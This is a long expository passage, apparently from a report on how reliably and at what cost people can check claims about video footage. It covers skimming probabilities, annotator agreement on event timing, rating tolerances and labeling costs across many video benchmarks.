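When someone skims a video by looking at one frame every *g* seconds, a frame shows an event lasting *d* seconds only if the event begins within the *d* seconds before that frame. Each gap of *g* seconds contains one such window.

If 128 thumbnails are taken from a 109-minute video, there is one every 51 seconds, so a 5-second event has about a 10% chance of appearing in at least one of them. The table gives the chance for other events and other numbers of thumbnails from the same video.

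| Evidence visible for | 128 thumbnails (every 51 s) | 654 thumbnails (every 10 s) | 6,540 thumbnails (every 1 s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 seconds | 1% | 5% | 50% |
| 5 seconds | 10% | 50% | 100% |
| 30 seconds | 59% | 100% | 100% |
| 60 seconds | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Scrubbing at random is less efficient than looking at evenly spaced thumbnails, because some stops fall close together and leave long gaps between others. If the evidence stays visible for 51 seconds, 128 evenly spaced stops are certain to land on it, while 128 random stops land on it only 63% of the time. People don't scrub at random, though. For example, a rater who knows that customers pay at the counter can skip the parts where nobody is standing there.

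Playing a *w*-second clip at each stop also raises the chance of seeing at least part of the event, to (*d* + *w*)/*g*. With 5-second clips at all 128 stops, the chance of seeing some of a 5-second event is 20%, and the clips take nearly 11 minutes to play.

What people miss when they skim depends on how long the evidence stays visible, which can be much longer than the event itself. In one gameplay video considered for *Moment-Video*, a character throws three shuriken (throwing stars) and an ammunition counter drops from 30 to 27. Someone who missed the throws could still work out the number from the counter, so the researchers masked the counter. Such a trace would help a rater. A broken window, for example, stays broken for the rest of the recording, although a thumbnail of it doesn't show who broke it.

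People who skim a video can miss many events because they leave no trace in later frames. In a sample of 300 Moment-Video questions, annotators marked 609 events that a viewer needed to see. The median event lasted 0.54 seconds, and 87.7% lasted no more than a second. In one video, a missile passes through a series of colors, and a viewer who catches only the beginning and end will see green and red but miss the yellow and orange in between.

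The formula gives a 54% chance of catching the median event at one frame per second. But two annotators who checked the frames given to various models found adequate evidence for only 42% to 44% of the events. Some frames fell within an event without showing which way something moved or how often it happened. A limit on the number of frames also left longer videos with fewer than one frame per second. With up to eight frames per second, the share of events with adequate evidence rose to between 90% and 97%. The formula is therefore best read as an upper limit, because it counts an event as caught even when the frame shows too little to settle anything.

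Watching a video doesn't guarantee a right answer. Fifteen people watched clips from the Moment-Video benchmark and gave 300 answers to a sample of its questions, of which 84.3% were marked correct. Half of the benchmark's videos last about eight seconds or less, so finding the right part can't have been very hard. People may have missed things, but some answers may also have been marked wrong because the reference answer was wrong.

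### Targets that people pass over

People can overlook a thumbnail that shows exactly what they are looking for. *Evaluating Keyframe Layouts for Visual Known-Item Search in Homogeneous Collections* (Jäckl, Kruchina and colleagues, 2025) measured how often this happens. In the study, 49 people each did 35 search tasks, using seven layouts. In each task, they were shown a target image and asked to find it among 200 thumbnails from underwater videos. In eight of the tasks the target was missing, and the correct response was to declare it absent.

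When the target was there, people found it in 24 to 32 seconds on average, depending on the layout. But they often scrolled past it first. The researchers counted an overlook whenever the target was fully visible and then left the screen, and there were 20 to 41 overlooks per 100 tasks. Most people went back and found it, but tasks with an overlook took another 45 seconds on average after the target first appeared.

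People wrongly declared the target absent in 1.6% to 6.3% of the tasks that contained it, or about 4% overall. The reliability of an "absent" verdict also depends on how often the target really was absent. Across the experiment, people correctly said the target was absent 392 times and wrongly said so about 57 times, so roughly one in eight of these verdicts was a mistake.

Confirming that a target was absent took 79 to 103 seconds, about three times as long as finding one. People scrolled the equivalent of at least two full passes through the grid before giving up. The "absent" button became available only after 30 seconds. A rater paid by the task might stop after one pass.

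People overlooked targets less often when thumbnails were arranged in four columns rather than eight, and shrinking the images in the four-column layout made little difference. The number of similar pictures on the screen may therefore matter more than their size, although the differences between layouts were not statistically significant. The targets people overlooked most tended to be among similar-looking thumbnails. Footage from a fixed security camera would be hard to skim for the same reason, since most of its frames are nearly identical.

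In other ways the task was easier than checking a claim. People could look at the target image again at any time, and the program flagged any wrong thumbnail they picked. A rater checking "a customer paid in cash" has no picture of the payment to match and gets no such correction. The target was also present in more than three quarters of the tasks, which gave people a good reason to keep looking. A rater going through hours of surveillance footage in which almost nothing happens has much less reason to expect to find anything, and may well miss more.

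### Searching with a storyboard and short clips

Someone who can play the footage around a promising thumbnail should do better than someone who sees only the thumbnails. In *Video-DCI*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) recorded how three people searched this way. The participants saw a storyboard of widely spaced frames, chose a video and a time, and played a short clip. They could then extend the clip, look somewhere else, or answer and cite the supporting footage. They had no titles, transcripts or descriptions.

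The test had two parts, with 50 human tasks in each. In one, people searched ten videos for a described moment. In the other, they answered open questions that required evidence from at least two videos in a pool. The pools averaged about 18 videos and 49 minutes of footage. One question was how a backstage adjustment changed the way a garment moved at a fashion show. The answer depends on footage of the garment before, during and after the adjustment.

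| Human result | Finding one moment | Answering from several videos |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant moments seen | 79.6% | 52.4% |
| Relevant videos cited | 85.9% | 58.6% |
| Average number of search rounds | 2.1 | 8.5 |
| Median time | 1.7 minutes | 10.6 minutes |
| Answer score, from 1 to 5 | – | 3.46 |

In the second part, people spent about a fifth of the pool's running time on each question and saw about half of the moments that the reference answer relied on. A question had three such moments on average, each lasting about 18 seconds, which is much longer than a nod or a shove.

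Two AI judges scored each answer from 1 (wrong or missing) to 5 (complete and correct). People averaged 3.46, while the best AI system, which used GPT-5.5, averaged 2.61. Yang and colleagues don't report what percentage of the human answers were fully correct, but the average suggests that many were partly right, as one would expect from people who had seen some of the evidence.

People also cited less than they saw. Their citations covered only 23.8% of the length of the reference moments, though they had seen at least part of 52.4% of those moments. Comparing the two figures exaggerates the loss, because a single glimpse counts as seeing a moment, while citing 6 seconds of an 18-second moment counts as only a third of it. When people had just one moment to find and saw it, they almost always included it in their final citation.

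People's main problem was never opening some of the relevant footage. The number of relevant moments they had seen stopped rising after a few rounds, so by then they had usually either found the moment or settled for something else. AI systems had more trouble recognizing what they had found. In the single-moment part, GPT-5.6 Sol saw a frame from the right moment in 84.7% of runs, more often than people did, but cited the right video in only 57.1%.

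### Known scenes in thousands of hours of video

People can search far larger collections successfully when they have good software. The Video Browser Showdown is an annual contest in which teams race to find scenes in a video collection. *Results of the 2025 Video Browser Showdown* (Rossetto, Schoeffmann and colleagues, 2025) reports that 17 teams searched nearly 4,000 hours of footage, with a limit of five to seven minutes per task. According to Video Browser Showdown's *VBS 2025*, every search task could be solved, most of them very quickly.

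The teams' software indexes frames from every video in advance. A searcher types a description, looks through the frames that match it best, then changes the description or asks for more frames like a promising one. In some tasks the searcher sees the target scene on a loop, and in others receives only a description of it.

Individual searchers don't solve every task. *Can Agents Win the Video Browser Showdown?* (Jäckl, Vopálková and colleagues, 2026) compared AI agents with the three best expert entries from each contest between 2024 and 2026. On tasks that involved finding a video and answering a question about it, the experts solved 12 to 14 out of 16. This is still impressive, since the whole collection would take more than five months to play nonstop.

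Skimming works unusually well when the task is to find one scene that the searcher knows exists. If a search fails, the searcher has reason to try another description. Finding the scene completes the task, however much footage remains unseen. A server also checks each submission immediately, so a searcher who submits a similar scene by mistake can keep looking.

### From finding an event to ruling it out

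Success in finding known scenes carries over to true claims that something happens in a video, because one clip of a customer paying in cash proves that it happened, however the rater found the clip. But the rater has to know what to look for. *Task Presentation and Human Perception in Interactive Video Retrieval* (2024) notes the long-recognized problem that people searching for a known scene can have a wrong or incomplete idea of it. A rater who imagines banknotes may pass over a customer paying in coins.

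An unsuccessful search is much weaker evidence that an event is absent. Suppose the claim "nobody opened the stockroom door" is equally likely to be true or false, and that if it is false, the door opened once for 5 seconds. A rater looks at 128 thumbnails of the 109-minute recording and sees no open door. The probability that the claim is true rises only from 50% to 53%, because the thumbnails would probably have missed such a short opening.

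Search software can fail in the same way on a larger scale. In the contest study, the AI agents used the same search software as the winners of the 2026 Showdown. In 46% of their successful searches for scenes described in text, the target wasn't in the top 100 results after the first query. Anyone who stopped after checking those 100 results would have wrongly concluded that the scene wasn't there. The agents also searched marine and surgical footage, where many scenes look alike. In 146 of their 154 failed runs on these collections, the target never appeared in the results. Yang and colleagues therefore designed their own agent so that a failed search never counts as evidence of absence. Their test doesn't measure how well people judge absence, since every question in it has an answer somewhere in the pool.

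Skimming also makes counts unreliable. If the stockroom door opened ten times for 5 seconds each, at independent random moments, the 128 thumbnails would have a 64% chance of showing at least one opening, but on average they would show only about one of the ten. The rater could multiply the number seen by ten, but the estimate would then be 0, 10, 20 or 30, depending on luck. To be sure of capturing every opening, the rater would need about 1,300 thumbnails. Looking through them would take roughly 9 to 11 minutes at the pace of the people who confirmed absences in the underwater footage, and the rater could still overlook some openings or mistake one long opening for two.

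The Showdown includes tasks that ask for as many examples of something as possible, but nobody knows how many examples all the teams missed. The collection is too large for anyone to mark every correct answer beforehand, so judges assess scenes during the contest, as teams submit them. The archive records which of those submissions were right.

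## How precisely can people say when something happened?

Two raters who find the same event in a video can still give different times for it. Researchers call identifying when an event starts and ends "temporal localization". They usually score it by comparing two intervals, such as two people's markings, or a model's answer and the answer key.

### Measuring temporal overlap

The standard score is temporal intersection over union (IoU), the time two markings share divided by the total time they cover. Suppose one rater marks a 10-second event from 0:00 to 0:10 and another marks it from 0:03 to 0:13. The markings share 7 seconds and cover 13, so the IoU is 7/13, or 0.54. If the event lasts 5 minutes and the second marking is again 3 seconds late, the markings share 297 seconds and cover 303, so the IoU is 0.98. Two markings of length *d* that are offset by *s* seconds have an IoU of (*d*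 − *s*)/(*d* + *s*), as long as *s* is less than *d*.

Many studies count two markings as a match if their overlap is at least 0.5. This allows a shift of up to a third of the event's length, which is 100 seconds for a 5-minute event but less than 0.2 seconds for a half-second one. The 82.8% agreement in the 2016 crowd study is based on a much looser threshold of 0.1, which two 10-second markings can meet even if they start 8 seconds apart.

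A low overlap score doesn't show what went wrong. A 4-second marking that lies entirely inside a 10-second event scores only 0.4. *Universal Video Temporal Grounding with Generative Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2025) therefore also reports the share of the predicted interval that lies inside the correct one (1 in this example) and the share of the correct interval that the prediction covers (0.4).

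### How well people agree

For *What Actions are Needed for Understanding Human Actions in Videos?* (2017), Sigurdsson, Russakovsky and Gupta had crowd workers mark the times of activities again in two existing datasets. The average overlap with the original times was 0.725 for Charades, which has half-minute videos of household activities, and 0.587 for the sports videos of MultiTHUMOS. Agreement was higher for longer activities.

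In Charades, 76.1% of the new markings had an overlap above 0.5. People agreed less when they had to match a whole sentence to a moment. In *Uncovering Hidden Challenges in Query-Based Video Moment Retrieval*, Otani, Nakashima and colleagues (2020) collected five new markings for each of 1,000 sentences from Charades-STA, which adds sentences to the Charades videos, and 1,288 sentences from ActivityNet Captions, a set of YouTube videos that average about two minutes. *TimeLens* (2025) revised both datasets using annotators who could not see the original times.

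*Towards Agentic Video Corpus Moment Retrieval* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) analyzed both sets of new markings. The table shows how often the overlap reached 0.5. The last column covers only the 872 and 1,314 sentences whose wording stayed the same in the revision.

| Sentences from | One new annotator and the original times | One new annotator and the other four | Revised times and the original times |
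|---|---|---|---|
| Charades-STA | 44.0% | 67.2% | 36.1% |
| ActivityNet Captions | 35.1% | 52.0% | 50.2% |

In both datasets, the new annotators agreed with each other more than with the original times. For Charades-STA, much of the difference arises because the original intervals come from activity labels that, by convention, include a few seconds before and after the action. The median original interval was 7.1 seconds, compared with 4.2 seconds for the new ones. When Xu and colleagues added 2 seconds to each side of the new intervals, agreement with the original times rose to 73.7%, while agreement with the other annotators fell to 51.6%.

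The same margin made little difference in ActivityNet Captions. There, the midpoints of a new marking and the other annotators' marking were typically 5.3 seconds apart, compared with 0.7 seconds in Charades-STA. The ActivityNet moments are much longer, but people may also have chosen different parts of the video.

People are usually less precise about when something ends than about when it starts. In the 2017 study, the median error for Charades was 0.9 seconds at the start and 1.4 seconds at the end. *Know-Show* (2025) reports average differences of 0.4 at the start and 0.7 at the end, presumably in seconds.

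Projects with detailed annotation procedures report much better agreement. For *AskStream* (2026), two annotators independently marked when an AI assistant should ask a question or give an answer, using a rule about the earliest valid moment. Their average overlap was 0.962 for asking and 0.971 for answering. *Event-STVG* (2026), which also had explicit rules for boundaries, reports 0.904. *ENIGMA-360* (2026) reports 0.899 for industrial videos and gives 0.60 to 0.75 as typical of datasets like ActivityNet. The projects also used different videos and events, so the procedures may not fully explain the better agreement.

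### Why people disagree

People disagree partly about where an action begins. *Trespassing the Boundaries* (2017) compares the intervals that three datasets mark for someone pouring sugar or oil. The first closely follows the pouring, the second starts when some oil is already in the pan, and the third also includes picking up the container and putting it down. The second looks like a mistake, but the first and third are both reasonable readings of "pour".

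Ends can be harder to locate because some activities have no natural end point. Filling a glass ends when the glass is full, but someone can stop watching television at any time. People don't always agree on which phrases describe an action with a natural end. In *Deep Temporal Reasoning in Video Language Models* (2025), annotators judged whether each Charades activity had one, and their agreement was 0.67 on Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect.

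An event may also happen more than once. In one of Otani and colleagues' examples, gymnasts practice jumps repeatedly, and all the moments that the new annotators marked fit the sentence to some extent. Comparing a person's marking with the closest of several others allows for this. On ActivityNet Captions, 72.4% of markings reached an overlap of 0.5 with the closest other marking, compared with 52.3% when the reference was the single most typical marking. Some of that difference comes from having more chances to match.

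Vague wording makes it even harder to say when something happened. *TimeLens* gives "the game continues" as an example of a sentence that nobody could locate definitively. Other sentences make sense only in context. Otani and colleagues' annotators had to find "Another child walks by the swing set" without seeing the surrounding sentences, so they had to guess which child "another" meant. A rater who receives one sentence from a model's summary can have the same problem.

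It may be unclear whether the time given in a sentence refers to an action or to someone talking about it. The annotators for *When Did It Happen?* (2022), a study of video blogs, therefore marked when actions were visible, whether or not the speaker was mentioning them at that moment.

Some disagreements are just mistakes. The *TimeLens* annotators found inaccurate times in 34.9% of the Charades-STA items.

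### Marking, correcting and choosing times

Agreement also depends on whether people mark an interval from scratch, correct someone else's, or choose from a list. *RVG-Bench* (Feng, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports results for the first two tasks on the same benchmark. It has 1,890 requests, such as "Locate the action that caused the burglar to fall", for videos that average just under two minutes.

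For 200 of these requests, two people each watched the video and marked an interval from scratch. The intervals had an average overlap of 0.737 with each other and 0.653 with the answer key. A fifth of the pairs had an overlap below 0.3, and these pairs account for more than half of the shortfall from perfect agreement. The disagreement therefore came more from people choosing mostly different footage than from people placing the edges of the same event slightly differently.

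AI models proposed the intervals in the answer key, and a reviewer watched each video and adjusted any interval that didn't precisely cover the event. Reviewers changed only 12.7% of the intervals in the finished benchmark, yet people who marked intervals from scratch reached an overlap of 0.7 with the key only 55.5% of the time. Reviewers probably accepted many boundaries that they wouldn't have drawn themselves. The comparison exaggerates this effect, though, because reviewers also knew from the proposed answer which event to look for.

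In *CineMME* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026), annotators checked and corrected machine-proposed start and end times for speech in short narrative clips, with a tolerance of less than one second. A second person then reviewed their work. The two stages agreed closely, at 0.89 to 0.94 on Cohen's kappa, another measure that allows for chance. But the reviewer could see the first person's annotations, and kappa measured only whether the two made the same decision, so it doesn't show how far apart their times would have been if they had worked independently.

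When people choose times from a list, small differences in their judgments don't show at all. In DiDeMo, another collection of videos with matching sentences, annotators marked moments as runs of fixed 5-second segments. Xu and colleagues had an AI system search this collection for described moments, and counted a success when it found the right video and reached an overlap of at least 0.5. Rounding the system's times to the nearest segment boundary raised its success rate from 14.9% to 41.3%. People had a similar advantage when they answered VideoOdyssey's questions about times with 96.4% accuracy, because the answer options contained the times.

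Choosing a time from a list inflates agreement the most, because the list removes small errors and rules out most wrong times. Correcting an existing answer also inflates it, because the second person starts from the first person's answer or the machine's. Having people mark times independently is the fairest test, but the score can still leave out the worst disagreements. For example, *Depictions of Depression in Generative AI Video Models* (2026) calculated overlap only for things that both coders agreed had appeared in a video.

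A rater who checks a model's timestamp is in the same position as someone correcting a proposed interval. If several raters approve the model's timestamp, it may have influenced them all. Asking a few raters to mark the event before they see the model's answer would show how large this effect is.

### What uncertain boundaries do to claims

The earlier claim "the man leaves before the alarm sounds" can be true or false depending on what "leaves" means. He might step through the door at 41:12 and close it behind him at 41:14, with the alarm sounding at 41:13. The claim is then true if leaving means stepping through the door, but false if it means closing it. Watching the footage again won't settle a disagreement between two raters who understand the word differently.

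Events can also overlap. *Scaling Egocentric Vision* (2018), which introduced the EPIC-KITCHENS dataset of kitchen recordings, allows one action to start before the previous one has finished. If a cook starts stirring while still pouring the milk, "she pours the milk, then stirs" is true if "then" refers to the order in which the actions started, but false if it means that the pouring had finished before the stirring began.

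If raters mark each event separately and each start time can be off by about a second, two events a second apart may easily be recorded in the wrong order. A rater who plays both moments together can usually see which came first, so claims about the order of close events need a direct comparison.

The median start and end errors for Charades can add up to an error of 2.3 seconds in an event's duration. That is about a third of a 7-second action but only 1% of a four-minute visit to a shop counter.

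Conventions can affect the recorded times more than these errors do, and averaging more raters' answers doesn't remove that effect. In both Charades-STA and ActivityNet Captions, the median original interval was 1.7 times as long as the median new one. Some events in EPIC-KITCHENS and *HD-EPIC* (2025), another kitchen dataset, are deliberately lengthened. If two selected annotators' intervals have an overlap above 0.5, the recorded event covers all the time that either of them marked, to avoid cutting it too short. With markings of 0:10 to 0:20 and 0:12 to 0:23, the recorded event lasts 13 seconds, which is longer than either annotator's interval.

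A claim's timestamp can be off by a couple of seconds without mattering in practice. If a summary gives 41:10 as the time the man leaves and he steps through the door at 41:12, someone who opens the recording at 41:10 will still see him go. Timestamps for the middle of an event are safer than timestamps for its start or end. In the 2017 study, a second annotator's marking covered 82.7% of the middle third of an activity on average. People are therefore likely to dispute "he is at the counter at 20:00" less often than "he reaches the counter at 18:00".

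### Stating a tolerance

A rating instruction can prevent many of these disputes by defining the event and saying how far off the time may be. A minimum overlap is a poor tolerance for this purpose, because it is too strict for short events and too lenient for long ones. A tolerance in seconds is easier to apply. For the claim "the man leaves the room at 41:10", the instruction could be:

1. Count the man as having left at the first moment when his whole body is past the doorway.
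2. Check that the right person does this. If not, mark the event as wrong, whatever the time.
3. Accept the time if it is within 5 seconds of that moment, in either direction.
4. Do not use the 5 seconds to judge order. Compare the two events directly, and choose "too close to tell" if you can't see which came first.

Suppose a claim says that the man left at 41:10, before the alarm sounded. If the alarm sounded at 41:12 and his whole body wasn't past the doorway until 41:13, the rater should accept the timestamp, which is 3 seconds early, but reject the claim that he left before the alarm. If a woman left at 41:10 and the man didn't leave until 41:40, the timestamp is wrong even though someone left at that time.

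The first rule is like the one in Sun, Lu and colleagues' *X-Stream* (2026), where experts adjusted some timestamps to the earliest moment when a question could be answered. Such a rule may not match what everyone means by "leave", but it gives all raters the same moment to look for.

The second rule is needed because a tolerance can hide a real error. In one of Xu and colleagues' examples, the sentence was about eating a sandwich, but the model had marked someone drinking. Widening the model's interval by 2 seconds on each side raised its overlap with the faulty original times from 0.07 to 0.54, which counted as a success. In 12 such cases, the wider interval passed even though the model's original interval didn't overlap the new annotators' typical marking. In 105 other cases, the margin corrected an unfair failure, because the model had already matched the new annotators.

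Raters also need to see enough footage around the stated time to apply the tolerance. In *Can an LVLM Perceive Event Boundaries Like a Human?* (2026), annotators judged each proposed event boundary from a clip that started one minute before it and ended one minute after. A clip of that length would show the man leaving at 41:40, so the rater could correct the stated time as well as reject it.

The tolerance should be wider than the differences between careful raters but narrower than any difference that matters to the user. For a homeowner looking for a moment in a recording, 30 seconds may be close enough. In a police report, an error of half a second could change whether someone appears to have reached into a pocket before or after an officer shouted, so the report should state the order rather than rely on two approximate times.

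The tolerances for different claims also have to be consistent. If times and durations both have a 5-second tolerance, a rater could accept a start and an end but have to reject the duration calculated from them.

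## What does checking cost in time and money?

Clear definitions and tolerances can prevent many disputes between raters, but each rater still has to be paid to watch the footage. For a long video, the cost of checking a claim depends mostly on how many other claims the rater checks during the same viewing.

### Sharing a viewing between questions

The clearest measurement comes from the 2016 experiment with household clips. Sigurdsson and colleagues fitted a straight line to the time, in seconds, that workers needed to watch a clip and answer *Q* questions:

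*T* = 14.1 + 1.15*Q*.

The time per question, *T*/*Q*, falls from 15.3 seconds with one question to 4.0 with five and 1.4 with 52.

In all, 674 workers completed 6,337 tasks, each paying $0.40 for about 150 seconds of work, or $9.60 an hour. At that rate, one pass through all 52 questions cost about $1.38 per clip when workers answered them one at a time (8.61 minutes) and $0.18 when they answered them together (1.10 minutes). Workers who answered them together found fewer of the activities but also reported fewer that weren't there.

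The single-question workers may not have watched everything. Their 8.61 minutes cover 52 viewings, or just under 10 seconds each, but an average clip takes 15 seconds to play at double speed. Workers who saw the activity could stop early, but most activities were absent from most clips, so others probably skipped ahead. At the speed given by the fitted line, 52 separate viewings would take 13.2 minutes.

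Two changes made workers spend longer on each viewing, and neither improved recall. Asking them to also describe the clip in about 20 words added 36 seconds. Requiring a yes or no to every question, instead of a tick for each activity seen, raised the time from 1.6 to 2.2 minutes and lowered recall from 63.3% to 55.7%.

### What repeated passes add

Sigurdsson and colleagues argued that the money is better spent on more workers. If each worker notices a share *r* of the activities, and an activity counts as found when at least one of *n* workers reports it, the expected recall is

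1 − (1 − *r*)^*n*.

Each worker misses an activity with probability 1 − *r*, and the formula assumes that the workers miss things independently. Workers who answered all 52 questions together had a recall of 45%, so for five of them the formula predicts 95%. In a later experiment, five such passes reached 85.3%:

| Questions per viewing | Passes | Minutes per clip | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
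| 1 | 1 | 7.1 | 66.7% | 83.0% |
| 5 | 2 | 6.2 | 74.8% | 74.6% |
| 52 | 3 | 3.8 | 76.7% | 83.8% |
| 52 | 5 | 6.3 | 85.3% | 81.2% |

The 45% and 85.3% figures come from separate experiments, which may explain part of the shortfall. The rest is probably because some activities were hard for everyone to notice.

Suppose, for example, that each worker has a 65% chance of noticing 60% of the activities, such as someone sitting on a sofa, and an 18% chance of noticing the other 40%, such as someone briefly touching a doorknob. One worker would then find 46% of the activities, three would find 75% and five would find 85%, all close to the measured results. Reaching 95% would take 11 workers, not five, because the activities that the first few workers miss are almost all hard to notice. The assumed percentages are invented to fit the results, and other combinations would fit too.

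Although workers missed some of the same activities, five quick passes together found more than one slow pass and took less time. But precision fell slightly between the third and fifth passes, since one worker's mistake is enough to add an activity that never happened. The recall figures cover only the activities already labeled in the dataset, an average of 3.7 per clip. The project eventually found 9.0 per clip, and workers may have missed more of the unlabeled ones.

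### A cost formula for long videos

The same reasoning gives a rough price for checking a claim about a long video:

cost per claim = *w* × *n* × (*D*/(*sK*) + *a*)

Here *w* is the hourly wage, *n* the number of raters, *D* the video's length in hours, *s* the playback speed, *K* the number of claims checked in one viewing, and *a* the answering time per claim in hours. The formula assumes that every rater watches the whole video once.

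Take a 109-minute video, the average length in VideoOdyssey, and three raters who watch at normal speed and need 20 seconds per answer. They earn $18 an hour, which is what Sun and colleagues paid their 31 expert annotators. For a single claim, the cost is

18 × 3 × (1.817 + 0.0056) = $98.

If 26 claims share the viewing, as in HourVideo, which has an average of 26 questions per video, the cost per claim is

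18 × 3 × (1.817/26 + 0.0056) = $4.07.

The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | One claim per viewing | 26 claims per viewing |
|---|---|---|
| Original example | $98.40 | $4.07 |
| Double speed | $49.35 | $2.19 |
| One rater instead of three | $32.80 | $1.36 |
| $10 an hour | $54.67 | $2.26 |
| 3 minutes per answer | $100.80 | $6.47 |

Sharing a viewing among claims cuts the cost per claim by a factor of 24, far more than any of the other changes. However many claims share a viewing, the cost per claim can't fall below $0.30, which pays for three 20-second answers. Splitting the video among several viewers would produce a verdict sooner but wouldn't reduce the total watching time.

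Checking 100,000 claims, roughly the scale of a preference dataset, costs $9.8 million if each claim gets a separate viewing and about $407,000 if claims about the same video share one. Shared viewing still takes about 22,600 hours of work, or 11 people working full-time for a year. It also covers only about 3,850 videos, compared with up to 100,000 if every claim is about a different one, so a developer who shares viewings to save money gets less varied training data.

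Finding a false claim costs even more, and the cost rises as models improve. If 45% of claims are false and raters catch every one, each false claim found costs about $9 with shared viewings. If only 5% are false, each costs $81 with shared viewings and nearly $2,000 with separate ones.

Stopping once two raters agree saves some of this money, because a third vote can't change the majority. If each rater is right 85% of the time and their errors are independent, the first two disagree on about a quarter of claims, so the average cost per claim falls from $98 to $74.

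With 26 claims, the first two raters will disagree about seven on average, and almost certainly about at least one. A third rater who watches the whole video again would cancel the saving. But if the first two note the times of what they saw, the third can go straight to the disputed moments. If each dispute takes one minute to check, the cost per claim falls from $4.07 to about $2.80. This can work even for the claim that nobody opened the stockroom door, since a rater who rejects it can note when the door opened.

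### Remembering claims for two hours

The saving from sharing depends on raters following 26 claims at once, and the evidence that they can comes from clips no longer than a minute. Within that range, sharing helped more with longer clips. With 4.4 minutes of work per clip, workers found 62.7% of the activities in 40- to 60-second clips when they answered all 52 questions together, but only 37.4% when they answered five at a time. Watching takes up more of the total time in a longer clip, so sharing can save more.

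Memory limits, however, may make it harder to check many events at once in a long video. Recall in the experiment dropped sharply beyond five to seven questions, even though workers had to keep the list in mind for only about 15 seconds of playback. A rater watching a 109-minute video would have to look out for every event on the list for nearly two hours, or remember at the end what happened an hour earlier. A worker who is unsure about a short clip can easily replay it, but replaying a long video would double the cost.

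If raters can handle only about five claims at a time, checking 26 takes five viewings and costs about $19 per claim. Letting them pause to write down times and rewind would instead cost about $5 per claim, including $0.90 for an extra minute from each of the three raters. No published experiment appears to have varied the number of claims per viewing for hour-long videos, so nobody knows how accurate raters would remain under either method.

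The best indirect evidence suggests that the cost per question is much closer to the shared price than to $98. The people who made almost no mistakes on 1h-walk averaged 8.5 minutes per question, so three of them would cost $7.67 per question at $18 an hour.

### The hours that dataset builders report

Reported working times suggest that 20 seconds per answer is optimistic for careful checking. *Beyond Static Artifacts* (Gu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of 33,000 questions about manipulated videos of faces. The marked segments average only 2.1 seconds, but checking a question took an average of 1.5 minutes when it was about blurred features or edges, 3 minutes when it was about the type, place or time of a fault, and 5 minutes when the checker had to compare every option with the whole video. *TimeBlind* (2026) reports 2 to 3 minutes per item for each of its two reviewers.

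Marking every error in a video takes much longer than answering a question about it. The annotators for *RoboGaze* (2026) looked for errors in AI-generated videos of robots, such as a gripper passing through a glass. They watched each clip once for an overall impression and again for possible errors, then scrubbed through each error at reduced speed to mark its start and end to a tenth of a second. One annotation pass took about 24 times the length of the clip.

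| Project | Main human work | Footage | Reported hours of work | Work per hour of footage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HourVideo | Selecting videos, checking and refining questions | 381 hours | Over 800 | Over 2 hours |
| CineMME | Correcting speech times and speakers, checking questions | About 40 hours | About 1,600 | About 40 hours |
| RoboGaze | Marking and describing every error | About 5 hours | 456 | About 90 hours |

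The footage figures for CineMME and RoboGaze are estimates based on typical clip lengths and reported working times. In CineMME, a clip usually lasted about two and a half minutes and took an average of 1.64 hours of work. Liu and colleagues estimate from platform logs that about 850 hours went to speech and speakers, 600 to questions and 150 to a final audit.

HourVideo is the closest to the formula's example. One person watching all 381 hours at normal speed and spending 20 seconds on each of the 12,976 questions would need about 453 hours, and three people doing the same would need 1,359 hours between them. Chandrasegaran and colleagues report more than 400 hours for the first round of human checks, which covered more questions than the final set. That is barely enough time to play all the footage once at normal speed, so the annotators probably skipped parts of it or played it faster.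 The total for the whole dataset also includes choosing the videos and refining the questions, so the hours beyond the first round aren't equivalent to more raters.

At the RoboGaze rate, by contrast, one pass over a 109-minute video would take about 44 hours and cost $785 at $18 an hour. This estimate extrapolates far beyond the clips in the set, the longest of which lasted about two and a half minutes. Even within this set, the 14% of clips longer than 40 seconds took up nearly half of the labeling time. Annotators also agreed less about whether longer clips contained an error, with kappa falling from 0.77 for clips of up to 15 seconds to 0.63 for those over 80 seconds.

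Pilot work and quality control also take time. *SVUBench* (2026), a benchmark for models that respond while a video is playing, took 906 hours, including 132 for pilot work, inspection and review. *OmniCompass* (2026), which tests whether models can locate and understand events using sight and sound, took about 1,800 hours, of which roughly 820 went on verification and a lead expert's time.

Checking questions about videos can take longer than writing them. In *Towards Video Thinking Test* (2025), writing 2,338 questions with answers and explanations took 1,169 hours, and having two people check each one took 1,403 hours. The paper gives a total of 8,227 hours for the whole project, but the stages it lists add up to 6,911.

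### Wages, training and incentives

Recent projects pay between about $8 and $18 an hour:

| Project | Work | Hourly pay |
|---|---|---|
| PlaylistEval | Choosing the better of two answers | $8.23 on average |
| CapRiCorn-1K | Labeling videos for a captioning benchmark | $10 |
| AVSCap | Writing captions | About $12 |
| LongVidSearch | Judging models' answers | $15 |
| X-Stream | Checking questions and answers | $18 |

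Captioning one clip in *AVSCap* (2026) took a graduate student about 20 minutes and cost about $4. *LongVidSearch* (Yu, Duan and Zhang, 2026) paid evaluators a fixed rate whatever their verdict, so they had no financial reason to approve or reject an answer.

Paying by the task rewards skimming. Under the formula, each rater earns $32.80 for watching a video once and checking one claim. A rater who skims the video in 20 minutes and collects the full amount earns $98 an hour. *CapRiCorn-1K* (2026) paid for time instead of completed items to discourage rushed work. Hourly pay removes the incentive to rush, but it may encourage slow work, and an employer still needs some way to tell whether raters watched the video.

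*SLVMEval* (2026) paid crowd workers by the task, with the price based on the expected time to watch and compare two videos. It collected 3,793 comparisons from 736 workers for about $2,685, or $0.71 per comparison. At $10 an hour, $0.71 covers a little over four minutes of one person's time.

Training can cost more than the checking itself. In the captioning project described in *Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight* (2026), new annotators typically needed one and a half to three months of paid training to reach 90% accuracy on test exercises. Training was the project's largest cost and the main reason it stopped at about 4,000 videos. Three months of full-time training at $18 an hour would cost over $9,000 per person. Spread over 100,000 claims, training 20 raters would add nearly $2 to the $4.07 per claim.

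### Paying for less watching

Software can reduce the watching time by marking a video before people review it. In trials for *GAZE* (2025), reviewing a one-hour video took 43 minutes with these marks instead of 60. A similar saving would cut the single-claim price in the example from $98 to about $70. The saving is worthwhile only if reviewers still notice events that the software failed to mark.

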